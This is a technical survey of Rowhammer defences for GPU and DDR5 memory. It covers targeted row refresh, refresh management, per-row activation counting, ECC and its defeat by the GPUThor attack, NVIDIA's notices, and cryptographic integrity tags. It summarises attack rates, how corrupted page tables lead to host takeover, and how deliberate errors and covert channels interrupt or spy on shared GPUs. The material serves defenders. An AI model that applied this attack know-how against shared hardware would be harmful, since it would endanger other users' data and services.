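In the GPUThor study, Lin and colleagues estimate that GDDR6 chips make a protective refresh only about once in 72 refresh intervals. They took a reproducible bit flip on an A5000 and repeated the test with different hammering rhythms. The flip recurred reliably only at rhythms that fit evenly into 72 intervals, and it almost disappeared at rhythms longer than 36 intervals. This is good evidence for a regular schedule, but it comes from one flip on one card, and the value of 72 may not hold for GDDR6 chips from other manufacturers.

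On the A6000, Hu and colleagues measured a refresh interval of about 1.4 microseconds, shorter than the 1.9 that the standard allows. If the same cycle applies there, the chip makes a protective refresh every

72 × 1.4 ≈ 101 microseconds.

One cycle of targeted row refresh is too short for an attacker to flip a bit. But if the schedule is predictable, an aggressor that escapes in one cycle can escape in the next, while the disturbance in the victim row builds up until the row's ordinary refresh.

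Hu and colleagues found a similar regularity on a smaller scale. On their A6000, the chip seemed to sample activations during only part of each refresh interval, and the chance of reproducing a bit flip depended strongly on when the aggressor rows were active.

From further tests, Lin and colleagues also suspect that the 16-entry tracker either keeps no counts or has counters that stop at a very low value. Such a tracker could not distinguish a slightly busy row from one close to the threshold. More frequent protective refreshes would help, but the chip would still need a good way to choose which rows to protect.

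### What TRR still prevents

TRR did limit GPUThor, whose bit flips disappeared when the aggressor rows next to a victim row took too large a share of the bank's activations. Lin and colleagues suggest that the chip always refreshes a victim once its neighbours account for about a third of all activations in a cycle, and other researchers have found a similar rule in HBM2.

Under this limit, GPUThor reached at most 110,000 activations of the aggressors in one refresh window. A bank can receive about 400,000 in that time, so TRR prevented an attacker from using most of them. A limit of 110,000 would probably have protected 2014 DRAM, whose threshold was about 140,000, but it is about nine times the threshold of GDDR6 chips that flip a bit after 12,300 activations.

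Targeted row refresh (TRR) stops simple attacks that use only one or two aggressor rows. On DDR4 and GDDR6, researchers had to learn something about TRR's tracker before they saw any bit flips. TRR is therefore probably more useful against accidental flips than deliberate ones, since an ordinary program is unlikely to spread its row activations in a pattern that the tracker misses.

TRR mainly makes a deliberate attack harder to develop, and adds much less difficulty to repeating it. With GPUHammer's method, Lin and colleagues took 20 hours on the A6000 and nearly 7 hours on the A4000 to find a flip suitable for corrupting a page table. With GPUThor, it took less than a minute on all four cards. The research behind that improvement was difficult, but later attackers can build on the published results.

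### What "no flips found" means

Several GPUs showed no flips in these studies, including the eight cards that Hu and colleagues tested from Ada, the generation after Ampere, and some other models that Lin and colleagues rented from cloud companies. The attacks tried so far do not work on those cards, but the results don't establish why.

A GPU may resist Rowhammer because its memory cells have a higher threshold, because its TRR is better, or because it uses another defence, such as refresh management. On DDR4, researchers can separate the effect of the cells from that of TRR by switching off refresh and measuring the threshold directly. They cannot do this on a graphics card because they lack the equipment for GDDR6. The difference matters because cells with a much higher threshold would give more lasting protection than better TRR, which a different attack might defeat.

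The amount of testing also matters. The one A6000 without flips in Hu and colleagues' study went through the same six-hour test as the others. On the least vulnerable of the remaining cards, this test found only seven flips. If the seventeenth card were a tenth as vulnerable, the expected number would be 0.7, and the chance of seeing no flips at all would be

e^(−0.7) ≈ 50%,

assuming that flips occur independently. A clean result for this card is therefore compatible with a substantial number of vulnerable cells. For the Ada cards, bad luck is a much less likely explanation, since all eight of them showed no flips.

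Even careful experiments can underestimate later attacks. Hu and colleagues found that activating the aggressor rows more intensely and for longer reduced the number of flips. Lin and colleagues later learned how the GPU combines memory requests, used the same general idea on another A6000, and found about 150 times as many flips per gigabyte.

Despite the clean results, NVIDIA's security notice on Rowhammer suggests that GPUs from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected, Lin and colleagues report in *GPUBreach*. For now, there appears to be no published attack on the newer cards, but their TRR has not been proven secure.

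## Refresh management and activation counting

Targeted row refresh has too little storage to track every busy row and too little time to refresh every victim. JEDEC has since added refresh management (RFM) to its DRAM standards to give the chip more time for these refreshes, and per-row activation counting (PRAC) to give every row its own counter. Both depend on commands from the memory controller, so researchers can check from outside whether a processor sends them.

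### How refresh management works

The controller keeps an activation counter for each bank and adds one whenever it opens a row there. As *RogueRFM* (2025) describes, the DRAM maker specifies an initial threshold, and recent research designs use 16 or 32. When the counter reaches the initial threshold, the controller can send a refresh management (RFM) command, which blocks activations for 410 nanoseconds and reduces the counter by the same threshold. The controller may postpone the command while the memory is busy, but only until the counter reaches a maximum threshold. The bank then accepts no more activations until an RFM command or an ordinary refresh lowers the counter.

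At most 67 activations of a DDR5 bank fit between two ordinary refresh commands, so a threshold of 32 gives the chip up to two extra chances to refresh rows in that time. A busy bank takes about 1.5 microseconds to open 32 rows, so a 410-nanosecond pause after every 32 would take up about a fifth of its time. The real loss is somewhat lower because ordinary refreshes also reduce the activation count.

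The standard does not specify what the chip does during the pause. *Self-Managing DRAM* (2022) calls it an "undocumented operation" and notes that RFM has no security proof. The bank's counter reaches the same value whether one row is activated 32 times or 32 rows are activated once each, so the chip still needs its own tracker to find the aggressor. The extra time does not help if the tracker is no longer tracking that row. A harmless program that opens many different rows triggers as many pauses as an attacker does.

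DDR5 has a variant, directed refresh management (DRFM), in which the controller specifies an aggressor row and the chip refreshes its neighbours. This suits defences that track rows in the controller. According to *MORDOR* (2026), many such defences are designed on the assumption that the controller must send these refreshes immediately, ahead of ordinary reads and writes, which may explain part of their overhead.

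### How activation counting works

With PRAC, each DRAM row has extra cells that store its activation count. When the controller closes the row, the chip reads the count, adds one and writes it back. If the count reaches the back-off threshold, the chip sends an alert signal to the controller.

According to *Loaded Dice*, the controller may continue normal work for up to 180 nanoseconds after an alert. It must then stop and send one, two or four RFM commands, each of which stalls the whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds. The chip uses this time to refresh the victims, and resets the aggressor's counter. The controller must then perform between one and four activations before the chip can send another alert. *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024) notes that the main advantage over plain RFM is that the controller pauses only when a row's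 victims need refreshing.

Exact counting, as in PRAC, makes a firm security proof possible. Every activation changes a counter, so no row can pass the limit unnoticed, whatever order of activations an attacker chooses. The proof then only has to establish how many activations can occur between the alert and the refresh. Sampling can only make a long series of misses unlikely, and a small table can lose a row's count.

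The alert matters because even a chip with perfect counters needs time to deal with the aggressors it identifies. In *MOAT*, Qureshi and Qazi (2024) consider a chip that has a counter for every row but no time beyond ordinary refreshes. They calculate that if it could deal with one aggressor every four refresh intervals, it would be safe only if its Rowhammer threshold were at least 2,195 activations. This scheme would protect the DDR5 chips measured so far, whose thresholds start at about 5,000 activations on each of two aggressors, but not a future chip with a threshold of a few hundred.

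### How many activations slip through

Suppose the chip sends an alert when a row's count exceeds 64. The 65th activation triggers it as the row closes. Successive activations of one bank are at least 52 nanoseconds apart with PRAC, so the 180 nanoseconds before the pause leave room for

180 ÷ 52 ≈ 3

more. A single busy row can therefore receive 65 + 3 = 68 activations before the chip refreshes its neighbours.

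A row can receive more activations before it is refreshed when several rows in a bank are near the limit together. In Qureshi and Qazi's *MOAT*, each alert deals with one row per bank while the others wait. At least four activations fit between consecutive alerts, three before the pause and one after it, and all of them can go to the waiting rows. In their example with four rows and seven activations between alerts, the last row can exceed the limit by 15, reaching 79. With many more rows and *MOAT*'s normal setting of four activations between alerts, they put the safe Rowhammer threshold at 99.

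An alert limit of 64 is therefore guaranteed to protect any chip whose rows can withstand 99 activations, and a limit of 128 protects chips with a threshold of 161. Qureshi and Qazi consider it impractical to protect chips with thresholds below about 40 to 50, however low the limit, because of the delay in the alert. Current DDR5 chips have thresholds far above this range, so manufacturers could set much higher limits than 64 for them.

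### What the proof depends on

JEDEC specifies the counters and the alert but leaves each manufacturer to decide which rows to refresh and when to send the alert. A poor choice can undo the benefit of exact counting. Panopticon, an earlier Microsoft design that inspired PRAC, stores the addresses of heavily activated rows, but not their counts, in an eight-entry queue. A row can keep receiving activations while it waits, and the chip cannot detect that its refresh has become urgent. Qureshi and Qazi found that a row could reach 1,152 activations in a version designed for a limit of 128.

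*MOAT* avoids this by also storing the count. It tracks only the most activated row in each bank, because an ordinary refresh can handle only one aggressor at a time. A row can be handled this way once its count exceeds 32, and a count above 64 triggers an alert. This takes 7 bytes of storage per bank, in addition to the counters in the rows.

The counters also need a safe reset. A chip can set a row's count to zero when it refreshes that row, but some neighbouring rows may not have been refreshed yet. The new count would then omit activations that have already disturbed those neighbours, and a row could receive twice the intended number of activations. To prevent this, *MOAT* refreshes rows in physical order and keeps copies of the counts for the two rows at the edge of the refreshed area.

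The proof also assumes that aggressor rows affect only rows within two positions, and it excludes RowPress, the effect of holding a row open. The safe threshold for *MOAT* depends on how many activations the system allows between alerts, rising from 99 with four to 135 with seven.

### What activation counting costs

PRAC slows memory because its alerts stop the whole channel and updating its counters makes closing a row take longer. Published slowdown figures differ widely, partly because some cover only one of these delays.

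Qureshi and Qazi simulated *MOAT* with an alert limit of 64 and found an average slowdown of 0.28%, with 2% for the worst-affected program. With a limit of 128, the slowdown was close to zero. They measured both against a PRAC system that never sends an alert, so the figures leave out any slowdown from updating the counters.

*Chronus* (2025) is much more pessimistic, concluding that the overhead of PRAC and periodic RFM is "prohibitively large" for chips with thresholds of 1,000 or less. It proposes a different layout to avoid much of this overhead. According to *CnC-PRAC* (2025), Chronus puts the counters in a separate part of the bank, so the chip can update a count while it accesses the data. In simulations, Chronus outperformed both PRAC and periodic RFM. However, each update needs an extra activation in the counter area. *CnC-PRAC* builds on the same layout and reduces the extra activations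 by grouping updates that fall in the same counter row.

In *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware*, Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025) checked the pessimistic figures on actual processors. PRAC raises the time to close a row from 16 to 36 nanoseconds, but shortens the time a row must stay open from 32 to 16. They set these timings on ordinary DDR5 modules with recent Intel desktop processors and ran SPEC CPU2017, a standard benchmark suite. They found that the simulator behind *Chronus* had applied the longer timings but not the shorter ones.

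| Study | Method | What it covers | Average slowdown | Worst program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qureshi and Qazi | Simulator | Alerts, at a limit of 64 | 0.28% | 2% |
| *Chronus*, as Kim and colleagues report it | Simulator | PRAC timings | 9.7% | 13.4% |
| The same simulator, corrected by Kim and colleagues | Simulator | PRAC timings | 5.8% | Not given |
| Kim and colleagues | Intel processor | PRAC timings | 1.06% | 3.28% |

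The hardware result is the best guide to desktop programs, although Samsung, a DRAM maker, partly funded the work and the tests did not use PRAC chips. The slowdown depends on how often a program needs a new row while another is open in the same bank, because the controller must wait for the old row to close, which takes 20 nanoseconds longer with PRAC. The average slowdown was 0.06% for the third of programs where this happened least often and 2.25% for the third where it happened most often. A controller that closes rows immediately after use hides most of the delay.

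### Leaks and slowdowns

An alert stalls every program on the memory channel, including those that use other banks, so one program can tell from the delay that another has activated a row many times. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) uses this to pass secret messages between two programs and to extract information from a program that is not cooperating. The leak comes from the counters and the alert, so it also affects *MOAT*, whose proof covers only bit flips. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) demonstrates a similar channel for secret messages.

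Alerts can also slow other users down. Qureshi and Qazi found in *MOAT* that deliberately triggered alerts could cut memory throughput by 52%. They consider this a minor concern because programs can already cause similar slowdowns by competing for the same banks.

RFM has the same kind of weakness, which *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated on NVIDIA graphics cards. The paper measured memory delays while another program was using the same part of a bank and used them to identify which application was running, scoring up to 95% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. A malicious program could also trigger the blocking on purpose and make other applications run 4.8 times slower on average. On a shared GPU, a defence against corrupted weights can therefore reveal something about the workload and give an attacker a new way to interrupt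 it.

### Which machines use them

DDR5 processors may not send RFM commands even when the memory supports them. Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues (2025), in *McSee*, used an oscilloscope on the memory bus to record the commands that Intel and AMD processors sent while heavily activating rows, and found no RFM commands. Jattke's doctoral thesis, *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations* (2025), confirms that none of the three processors tested used RFM.

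Of the 29 DDR5 modules the team examined, 55% listed valid RFM settings. The paper's abstract gives the share that require RFM for proper protection as a third of the devices, but the *McSee* project page gives it as 14%. In either case, some modules needed RFM commands that these processors never sent.

The newer of the two Intel processors, from the Raptor Lake generation, had another defence: it refreshed the neighbours of activated rows at random. This resembles pTRR, which Frigo and colleagues had found only on an older server processor. Each activation had a 0.091% chance of triggering the extra refresh, or about 1 in 1,100. By the formula in Intel's patent, the chance that 13,200 activations all fail to trigger it is

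(1 − 0.00091)^13,200 ≈ 6 × 10^−6.

An attacker can try many times, and Jattke and colleagues estimate a roughly 50% chance of success within an hour against a chip with that threshold. At a threshold of 18,800, reaching the same chance takes about a week. The weaker DDR5 chips have thresholds below both of these, so they still depend on the TRR inside the memory.

These results apply to desktop processors from before 2026. The probe fits only the unbuffered modules used in desktops, and would need changes for the registered modules common in servers. The results therefore do not show whether current server processors use RFM.

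Some GPUs, by contrast, do appear to use RFM. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found delays that match RFM on the GeForce RTX 3070 Ti, RTX 3080 and RTX 4060, and on the Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer with low-power LPDDR5 memory. The cards appear to divide each bank into two or three parts with separate counters. The evidence is indirect, since the team measured delays from ordinary GPU programs and did not observe the RFM commands themselves. But the delays were several times longer than those from ordinary competition for a bank, and the cards behaved much as the standard describes.

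GPUThor flipped no bits on the GDDR6X or HBM cards that Lin and colleagues tested. They suggest that RFM in some of the GDDR6X cards may be one reason for the result on those cards. The HBM3, DDR5, LPDDR5 and GDDR6 standards all include RFM, but a particular accelerator may not use it. GPUThor did flip bits on workstation cards with GDDR6, so a buyer cannot tell from the memory type alone whether RFM is active.

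JEDEC added PRAC to DDR5 as an optional feature in 2024, so a buyer cannot assume that a DDR5 module has the counters or that the processor responds to the alert.

### The cost for GPU workloads

Lin and colleagues list RFM and PRAC among the defences that could stop GPUThor, but say that the overheads of PRAC and similar hardware defences on GPUs "remain unexplored". The 4.8-fold slowdown on NVIDIA cards came from a deliberate attack, so it is weak evidence of how much RFM would slow a model running normally.

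The CPU results suggest that PRAC should add little overhead to a language model, because the model reads its weights in long runs, which can use much of a row before the controller closes it. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that NVIDIA's controllers close rows soon after use, the policy that worked best in Kim and colleagues' tests. But thousands of GPU threads work at once, and their requests may open many rows in the same bank. RFM would then pause the bank often, even if no row came close to its threshold. PRAC would send few alerts but would still add a counter update to every activation.

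## Error-correcting memory and its limits on GPUs

Owners of NVIDIA's workstation graphics cards can switch on error-correcting code (ECC), but they cannot add refresh management or activation counters to these or any other graphics cards. ECC stopped every published Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA's workstation cards until August 2026, when Lin and colleagues bypassed it with GPUThor.

### How SECDED works

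SECDED corrects one flipped bit and detects two. A small example is the version of the extended Hamming code that protects four data bits with four check bits. Longer codes work on the same principle.

Number the first seven bits of the code word from 1 to 7. The data bits occupy positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and three of the check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4. Each of these three makes the number of 1s even in its own group:

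- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The last check bit makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. For the data 1011, the seven numbered bits are 0110011 and the last check bit is 0.

With these groups, the numbers of the failed checks add up to the position of a single wrong bit. If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6. The total number of 1s is now odd, as it always is after one flip, so the memory flips bit 6 back.

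If bits 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, but check 2 still passes because it covers both bits. The numbers of the failed checks add up to 5, which would indicate an error in bit 5 even though that bit is correct. But the total number of 1s is even, which rules out a single flip, so the memory reports a detected uncorrectable error (DUE) and leaves bit 5 unchanged.

If bits 1, 3 and 5 flip, all three checks fail and the total is odd. A single flip of bit 7 would produce the same result. The memory therefore flips bit 7, which was correct, and delivers the wrong data.

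| Flipped bits | Failed checks | Number of 1s | Response | Data delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Even | None | 1011 |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips bit 6 back | 1011 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 4 | Even | Reports a DUE | None that a program should use |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 1, 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips bit 7 | 0110 |

In this small code, every triple flip leads to a wrong repair. In longer codes, some triple flips point to a position that does not exist, so the memory can detect them. The rest cause silent data corruption (SDC), and the error log records only a successful repair.

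### System-level ECC, on-die ECC and Chipkill

System-level ECC works in the memory controller, which computes the check bits before each write and tests them after each read. It also covers errors on the wires between the controller and the DRAM, and it can report errors to the driver. Owners of NVIDIA workstation cards can switch this kind of ECC on or off.

With on-die ECC, the DRAM chip repairs data before sending it out. *GPUHammer* (Lin et al.) lists the A100, the H100 and the GeForce RTX 5090 among the GPUs that have it, and states that it corrects single flips and detects double flips by default. The owner has nothing to configure, but the repairs are harder to see from outside the chip, so a chip under attack can appear healthy. On-die ECC also fails when too many bits flip in one code word, and the Phoenix attack flipped bits in DDR5 despite it.

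Chipkill, which IBM promoted for servers in the 1990s, is a stronger form of system-level ECC. It spreads each code word over several chips and can correct any number of flips in one chip's share, even if that chip returns only errors. Flips in two chips' shares of the same word can still defeat it. The chips on a server module open the same row together, so one attack may disturb several of them.

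In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues suggest Chipkill as a stronger defence for GPUs, but expect it to take up noticeable storage and bandwidth. The A6000's memory layout is another obstacle because each memory controller reads from a single GDDR6 chip, so a Chipkill code would have to combine data from several controllers.

### What NVIDIA's GDDR6 cards appear to use

NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code used in its GDDR6 cards. Building on an earlier estimate, Lin and colleagues infer that the cards store 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, an overhead of 6.25%. That takes up about 3 of the 48 gigabytes on an A6000.

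Tests that hammered an A6000 with ECC on suggest that each block of 32 bytes contains two code words, each with 128 data bits and 8 check bits. Every DUE involved at least two flips within the same 32 bytes. In some other blocks, the ECC repaired two flips at once, which SECDED can do only if they fall in different code words.

But 8 check bits are one too few for full SECDED on 128 data bits. To repair any single flip, the code needs a different check result for each of the 128 + 8 = 136 positions, plus one for a word without errors. Eight bits give 256 results, which is enough. Detecting every double flip takes a ninth bit, which has the same role as the last check bit in the small example. With only eight, some double flips would look like single flips, and the memory would silently "repair" the wrong bit.

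The test results do not fit such a code well. Lin and colleagues recorded 94 DUEs on this card and only one silent error, caused by three flips. When the card detected a double flip, it also changed other bits, leaving 2 to 13 wrong bits, about five on average. A plain SECDED circuit would have left the data unchanged. The 6.25% storage figure is therefore plausible, but the layout of the code words is unconfirmed.

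ECC also slows GDDR6 cards down, because they keep the check bits in a separate region of the same memory, which adds memory traffic. Server memory modules have extra chips for the check bits. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues found that turning on ECC on an A6000 reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and made machine-learning programs from MLPerf Inference, a standard benchmark suite, run 3% to 10% slower.

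### NVIDIA's two notices

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer with security notice 5671. IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a mailing-list copy of an article in *The Register*, dates the notice July 9, 2025. In it, NVIDIA acknowledges a successful attack on an A6000 with system-level ECC turned off. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the notice's warning that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings".

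The main advice in July 2025 was to switch on system-level ECC, which was good advice at the time because no known attack on a GPU worked with ECC on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists the workstation and data-centre products concerned, which range from the older Volta and Turing generations to Hopper and Blackwell.

NVIDIA issued a second notice, number 5873, in August 2026 after GPUThor, and it relies less on ECC than the first. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions, passed the guidance on to its members. NVIDIA still recommends system-level ECC, but warns against treating it as a complete defence and advises combining it with the IOMMU. A driver update alone does not solve the problem, and NVIDIA also recommends monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing who shares each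 GPU, and choosing data-centre products where security matters most.

OSG adds that its pool has included the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti, which also have GDDR6 memory, although NVIDIA has not confirmed that either is vulnerable. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on an A10 and found no bit flips.

### Why the early attacks failed against ECC

The early GPU attacks flipped too few bits for two of them to be likely to fall in the same code word. If *n* flips land at random among *N* code words, the expected number of words with two flips is about

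*n*² ÷ (2*N*).

A bank of the A6000 holds 128 megabytes, or about 8.4 million words of 16 bytes. GDDRHammer, the strongest of the early attacks, found about 95 flips per bank on this model, which gives

95² ÷ (2 × 8.4 million) ≈ 0.0005

double flips per bank. At that rate, all 384 banks of the card together would contain about 0.2, so most cards would have none at all.

GPUThor flips about 150 times as many bits per bank on the A6000. The expected number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so it rises by a factor of about 23,000, to 12 per bank.

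Lin and colleagues checked how often this happens by counting how many flips fell within the same 16 bytes on their four cards with ECC off. The table compares their counts with those the formula predicts from each card's average flip rate.

| Card | Double flips expected by chance | Double flips found | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 266 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 49 | 53 | 0 |
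| RTX A4500 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| All four | 335 | 387 | 2 |

Chance explains most of the double flips, so an attacker needs only a high enough overall flip rate, not a way to aim two flips at the same word. The counts depend on the layout, which is unconfirmed. Lin and colleagues found 782 double flips and four triple flips within 32-byte blocks.

### GPUThor with ECC on

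Attackers had already beaten SECDED on CPUs. Lin and colleagues cite ECCploit, a 2019 attack on DDR3 server modules, and ECC.fail, a 2025 attack on DDR4 servers. On those machines, a read took measurably longer when the ECC corrected a bit, so the attackers could tell when they had caused a flip. NVIDIA GPUs show no such delay, but the driver counts corrected errors and an ordinary user can read the count, which gives an attacker similar information.

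Lin and colleagues ran a separate campaign with ECC on, but only on an A6000 that they owned. Their other three cards were in the cloud, where the provider did not let them enable ECC. Over four banks, the A6000 produced 94 detected uncorrectable errors (DUEs) and one silent data corruption (SDC). It averaged 23.5 DUEs per bank in about a day of hammering, or roughly one an hour. They estimate one every 20 minutes for the A5000 but did not test this.

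The single SDC shows that silent corruption is possible on this card, but gives little indication of how often it happens. By the same kind of estimate as before, four banks of an A6000 should contain only about 0.03 triple flips. The flips may cluster more than the estimate assumes, the campaign with ECC on may have reached more weak cells, or the researchers may have been lucky.

Some press reports treat the two campaigns as one. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a takeover of the host computer on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) presents the two triple flips as failures of active ECC, but they occurred on the A5000 with ECC off. It also gives a rate of one GPU reset every two hours, about half the rate in the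 paper.

### How a detected error can still do harm

A DUE should stop a program before it can use the wrong data. On the A6000, however, the driver took about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs already running on the GPU. During that time, the CPU could not start new work on the GPU, but those programs could still read the corrupted data.

This delay probably matters little for a model's weights, because the model stops almost at once and most of its unfinished results are lost. It matters much more for a page table, because a program can exploit a corrupted entry well within 10 milliseconds. Of the 94 DUEs, 26 changed page-table bits that an attacker could exploit in this way.

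Whether the attacker could take over the host computer depended on the type of error. After the SDC, the attacking program kept running, so Lin and colleagues had time to use the method from GPUBreach, which works with the IOMMU on. After a DUE, 10 milliseconds was too short for that method, and they succeeded only with the IOMMU off, when the GPU can write directly to protected parts of main memory. The final steps took less than a millisecond, and the attacker kept full control of the computer after the GPU programs crashed.

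NVIDIA's advice to check the IOMMU is useful because it is often off by default on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Turning it on blocks the demonstrated route from a DUE to the host, and exploitable DUEs were far more common than SDCs on the A6000. But according to OSG, NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover. Even "substantially limit" is doubtful for the SDC route, since that takeover worked with the IOMMU on.

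A DUE also disrupts service even when nobody exploits the corrupted data. On these cards, it stops every GPU program, including other users' programs, and the card stays unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues cite an average repair time of 0.3 hours for GPU machines in the cloud. By causing about one DUE an hour, an attacker could keep such a machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. A model server would lose further time reloading its weights.

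### Row remapping

After a DUE, the GPU permanently retires the affected row and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. This works well for an occasional defective row, but a bank has only eight spares. A ninth DUE in the same bank sets a failure flag, and so do 512 DUEs across the whole card. The owner can then ask NVIDIA for a replacement card.

Eight spares are too few against an attack that causes an average of 23.5 DUEs per bank in a day. The A6000 reached the failure flag within 18 hours. After that, the bank could not retire more rows, so its double flips stayed in place and became repeatable. Lin and colleagues also note that a dishonest owner could deliberately use up the spares to get a free replacement.

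Remapping also responds only to detected uncorrectable errors (DUEs). A row that causes corrected errors stays in use, even though one more flip in the same word would be uncorrectable. A row that causes silent data corruption (SDC) also stays in use. Some newer Blackwell GPUs can replace a whole memory channel after repeated remapping failures. This slows an attack through DUEs but does not prevent it.

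Software could act earlier, when ECC corrects the first flip. Copy-on-Flip, a 2023 defence for CPUs, moves data out of memory where ECC has started to correct errors. Lin and colleagues think such methods could work on GPUs but would need driver support.

### Error containment

Error containment limits the effects of a DUE to the program that encountered it, so other programs keep running and the card does not need a full reset. NVIDIA introduced it on data-centre GPUs with the A100, along with a feature that takes the bad memory page out of use while the GPU is running. None of the four cards that GPUThor works on has error containment.

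Containment would remove much of what an attacker gains by causing detected uncorrectable errors (DUEs) to disrupt other users. It does not help against silent data corruption (SDC), because the hardware detects no error to contain. Nobody appears to have tested containment against a real Rowhammer attack, since the published attacks have flipped no bits on the GPUs that support it.

### Monitoring the error counters

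The corrected-error count can reveal an attack long before it succeeds. In the campaign with ECC off, the A6000 had about 14,300 flips per bank but only about 13 double flips. An attacker who hammers a whole bank in search of a double flip should therefore cause many corrected errors first. A healthy card should show few, so a sudden rise deserves investigation.

However, Lin and colleagues report that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops. An operator who checks it once a month may see a high number but not when the errors occurred. It is better to record the count often and raise an alarm at the first unusual increase. The driver also does not log which bits ECC has corrected, which makes it harder to tell an attack from a failing chip.

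Silent data corruption (SDC) can be logged as a corrected error. When three bits flipped in one word on the A6000, the card counted a single corrected error and the program continued. The counter does not distinguish this from a proper repair, so a model may have used a corrupted weight even if the log shows no detected uncorrectable error (DUE). Checking the weights themselves would catch the corruption.

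### Whether ECC is still worth switching on

ECC remains a strong defence for model weights. It would have repaired the single flips that ruined the image classifiers in *GPUHammer*. With ECC on, an attacker who wants a model to keep running with wrong weights has to cause silent data corruption, which happened only once in the campaign on the A6000. The three flips and the wrong repair would also have to affect bits that matter to the model.

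ECC slows the attack on page tables but does not stop it. With ECC off, GPUThor needed less than a minute to find a suitable flip. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues needed about four days to find suitable errors without triggering the remapping, and then less than two minutes to exploit them. The search relied on flips that ECC corrected, so an operator who watches the corrected-error counter has several days to notice the attack.

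ECC makes it easier for an attacker to interrupt a service. Two flips among a model's weights might have no visible effect with ECC off, but with ECC on they stop every program on the card. However, GPUThor can also disrupt a card without ECC by corrupting weights or page tables. The victim may not notice that the results are wrong, which is harder for most operators to deal with than a crash.

The A5000 may be at greater risk than these results suggest. With ECC off, it had nearly six times as many double flips as the A6000 and both of the triple flips, so silent errors are probably more common on it. However, no one has published a test with ECC on.

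ECC can slow a GPU by up to 10% and takes up about a sixteenth of its memory. That is reasonable on a shared card, or on any card that runs code from people the owner does not fully trust. It is harder to justify on a single-user machine that runs only trusted programs, although ECC would still protect it against accidental errors. ECC also becomes much more effective when another defence reduces the number of flips. If flips land at random, a tenfold reduction leaves about a hundredth of the double flips and a thousandth of the triple flips.

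## Cryptographic integrity checks on memory

ECC may miscorrect a code word in which three bits have flipped and return wrong data. A cryptographic integrity check makes such silent errors very unlikely, however many bits flip. The processor computes a message authentication code (MAC) from the data and a secret key when it writes a block to memory, and stores this short tag with the block. When it reads the block back, it checks that the tag still matches the data.

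Engineers design ECC for random errors, so it has no key, and anyone who knows the code can work out which sets of bit flips would pass its checks. *SafeGuard* (Fakhrzadehgan, Patt and colleagues, 2022) rejects ordinary checksums because an attacker can likewise work out their regular pattern. A MAC depends on a secret key, and without it an attacker cannot tell which altered block would match. However, a mismatch shows only that the block changed, not which bit, so repair takes extra work.

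### What happens on a read

Juffinger, Lamster and colleagues (2023), in *CSI:Rowhammer*, describe a design in which the processor draws a new random key at every start and hides it from all software. A read then works as follows:

1. The memory controller fetches the data and the tag together.
2. It recomputes the MAC from the key, the data and the block's physical address.
3. It compares the result with the stored tag and passes the data on if they match.
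4. If they differ, it flips one bit after another and recomputes the MAC each time, until it finds a match. This repairs a single flip.
5. If that fails, it alerts the operating system, which tries other repairs or stops the program.

The message authentication code (MAC) depends on the address, so an attacker cannot reuse a valid tag at another address. Computing the MAC for a 32-byte block takes about 5 nanoseconds, compared with about 113 nanoseconds for the memory access.

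The check prevents harm only if the controller holds the data back until the check finishes. On the A6000, the 10-millisecond delay after a detected error was long enough for an attack. Juffinger and colleagues mention that a processor could save time by starting work on the data before the check finishes, but warn that this could weaken security.

### Why encryption alone does not detect a flip

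Many server processors can encrypt memory, usually with AES, a cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. If one bit of an encrypted block flips, decryption still produces 16 bytes, but they are effectively random. Without a tag, the processor has no sign that anything is wrong. (Some encryption modes instead combine the data with a stream of key bits. A flip then changes the same bit of the decrypted data.)

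A scrambled block can do more damage to a model than the original flip. Sixteen bytes hold eight FP16 weights, and scrambling gives each of them a random exponent between 0 and 31. Nine of these 32 values produce a magnitude of at least 256, an infinity or an invalid number. The chance that this happens to at least one of the eight weights is

1 − (23/32)^8 ≈ 93%.

In unencrypted memory, most random bit flips miss the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight and do little harm. INT8 weights are safer than floating-point weights because even a scrambled INT8 value stays within the format's narrow range.

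Encryption takes away the attacker's control over the value a bit flip produces, which makes it harder to plant a backdoor or redirect a page-table entry. It also helps against RAMBleed, an attack that uses Rowhammer to infer the contents of neighbouring rows. Encryption works well with integrity tags. In CSI:Rowhammer, the tag covers the encrypted data, so the system can repair a flip before decryption spreads it over the whole block.

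### How long the tag must be

A randomly changed block passes an *n*-bit tag with probability 2^−*n*, so an attacker has to corrupt 2^*n* blocks on average before one gets through. At one corrupted block per second, a 28-bit tag should last

2^28 seconds ≈ 268 million seconds ≈ 8.5 years.

The table also gives the time for a faster attack, which corrupts one block in every 64-millisecond refresh window of DDR4.

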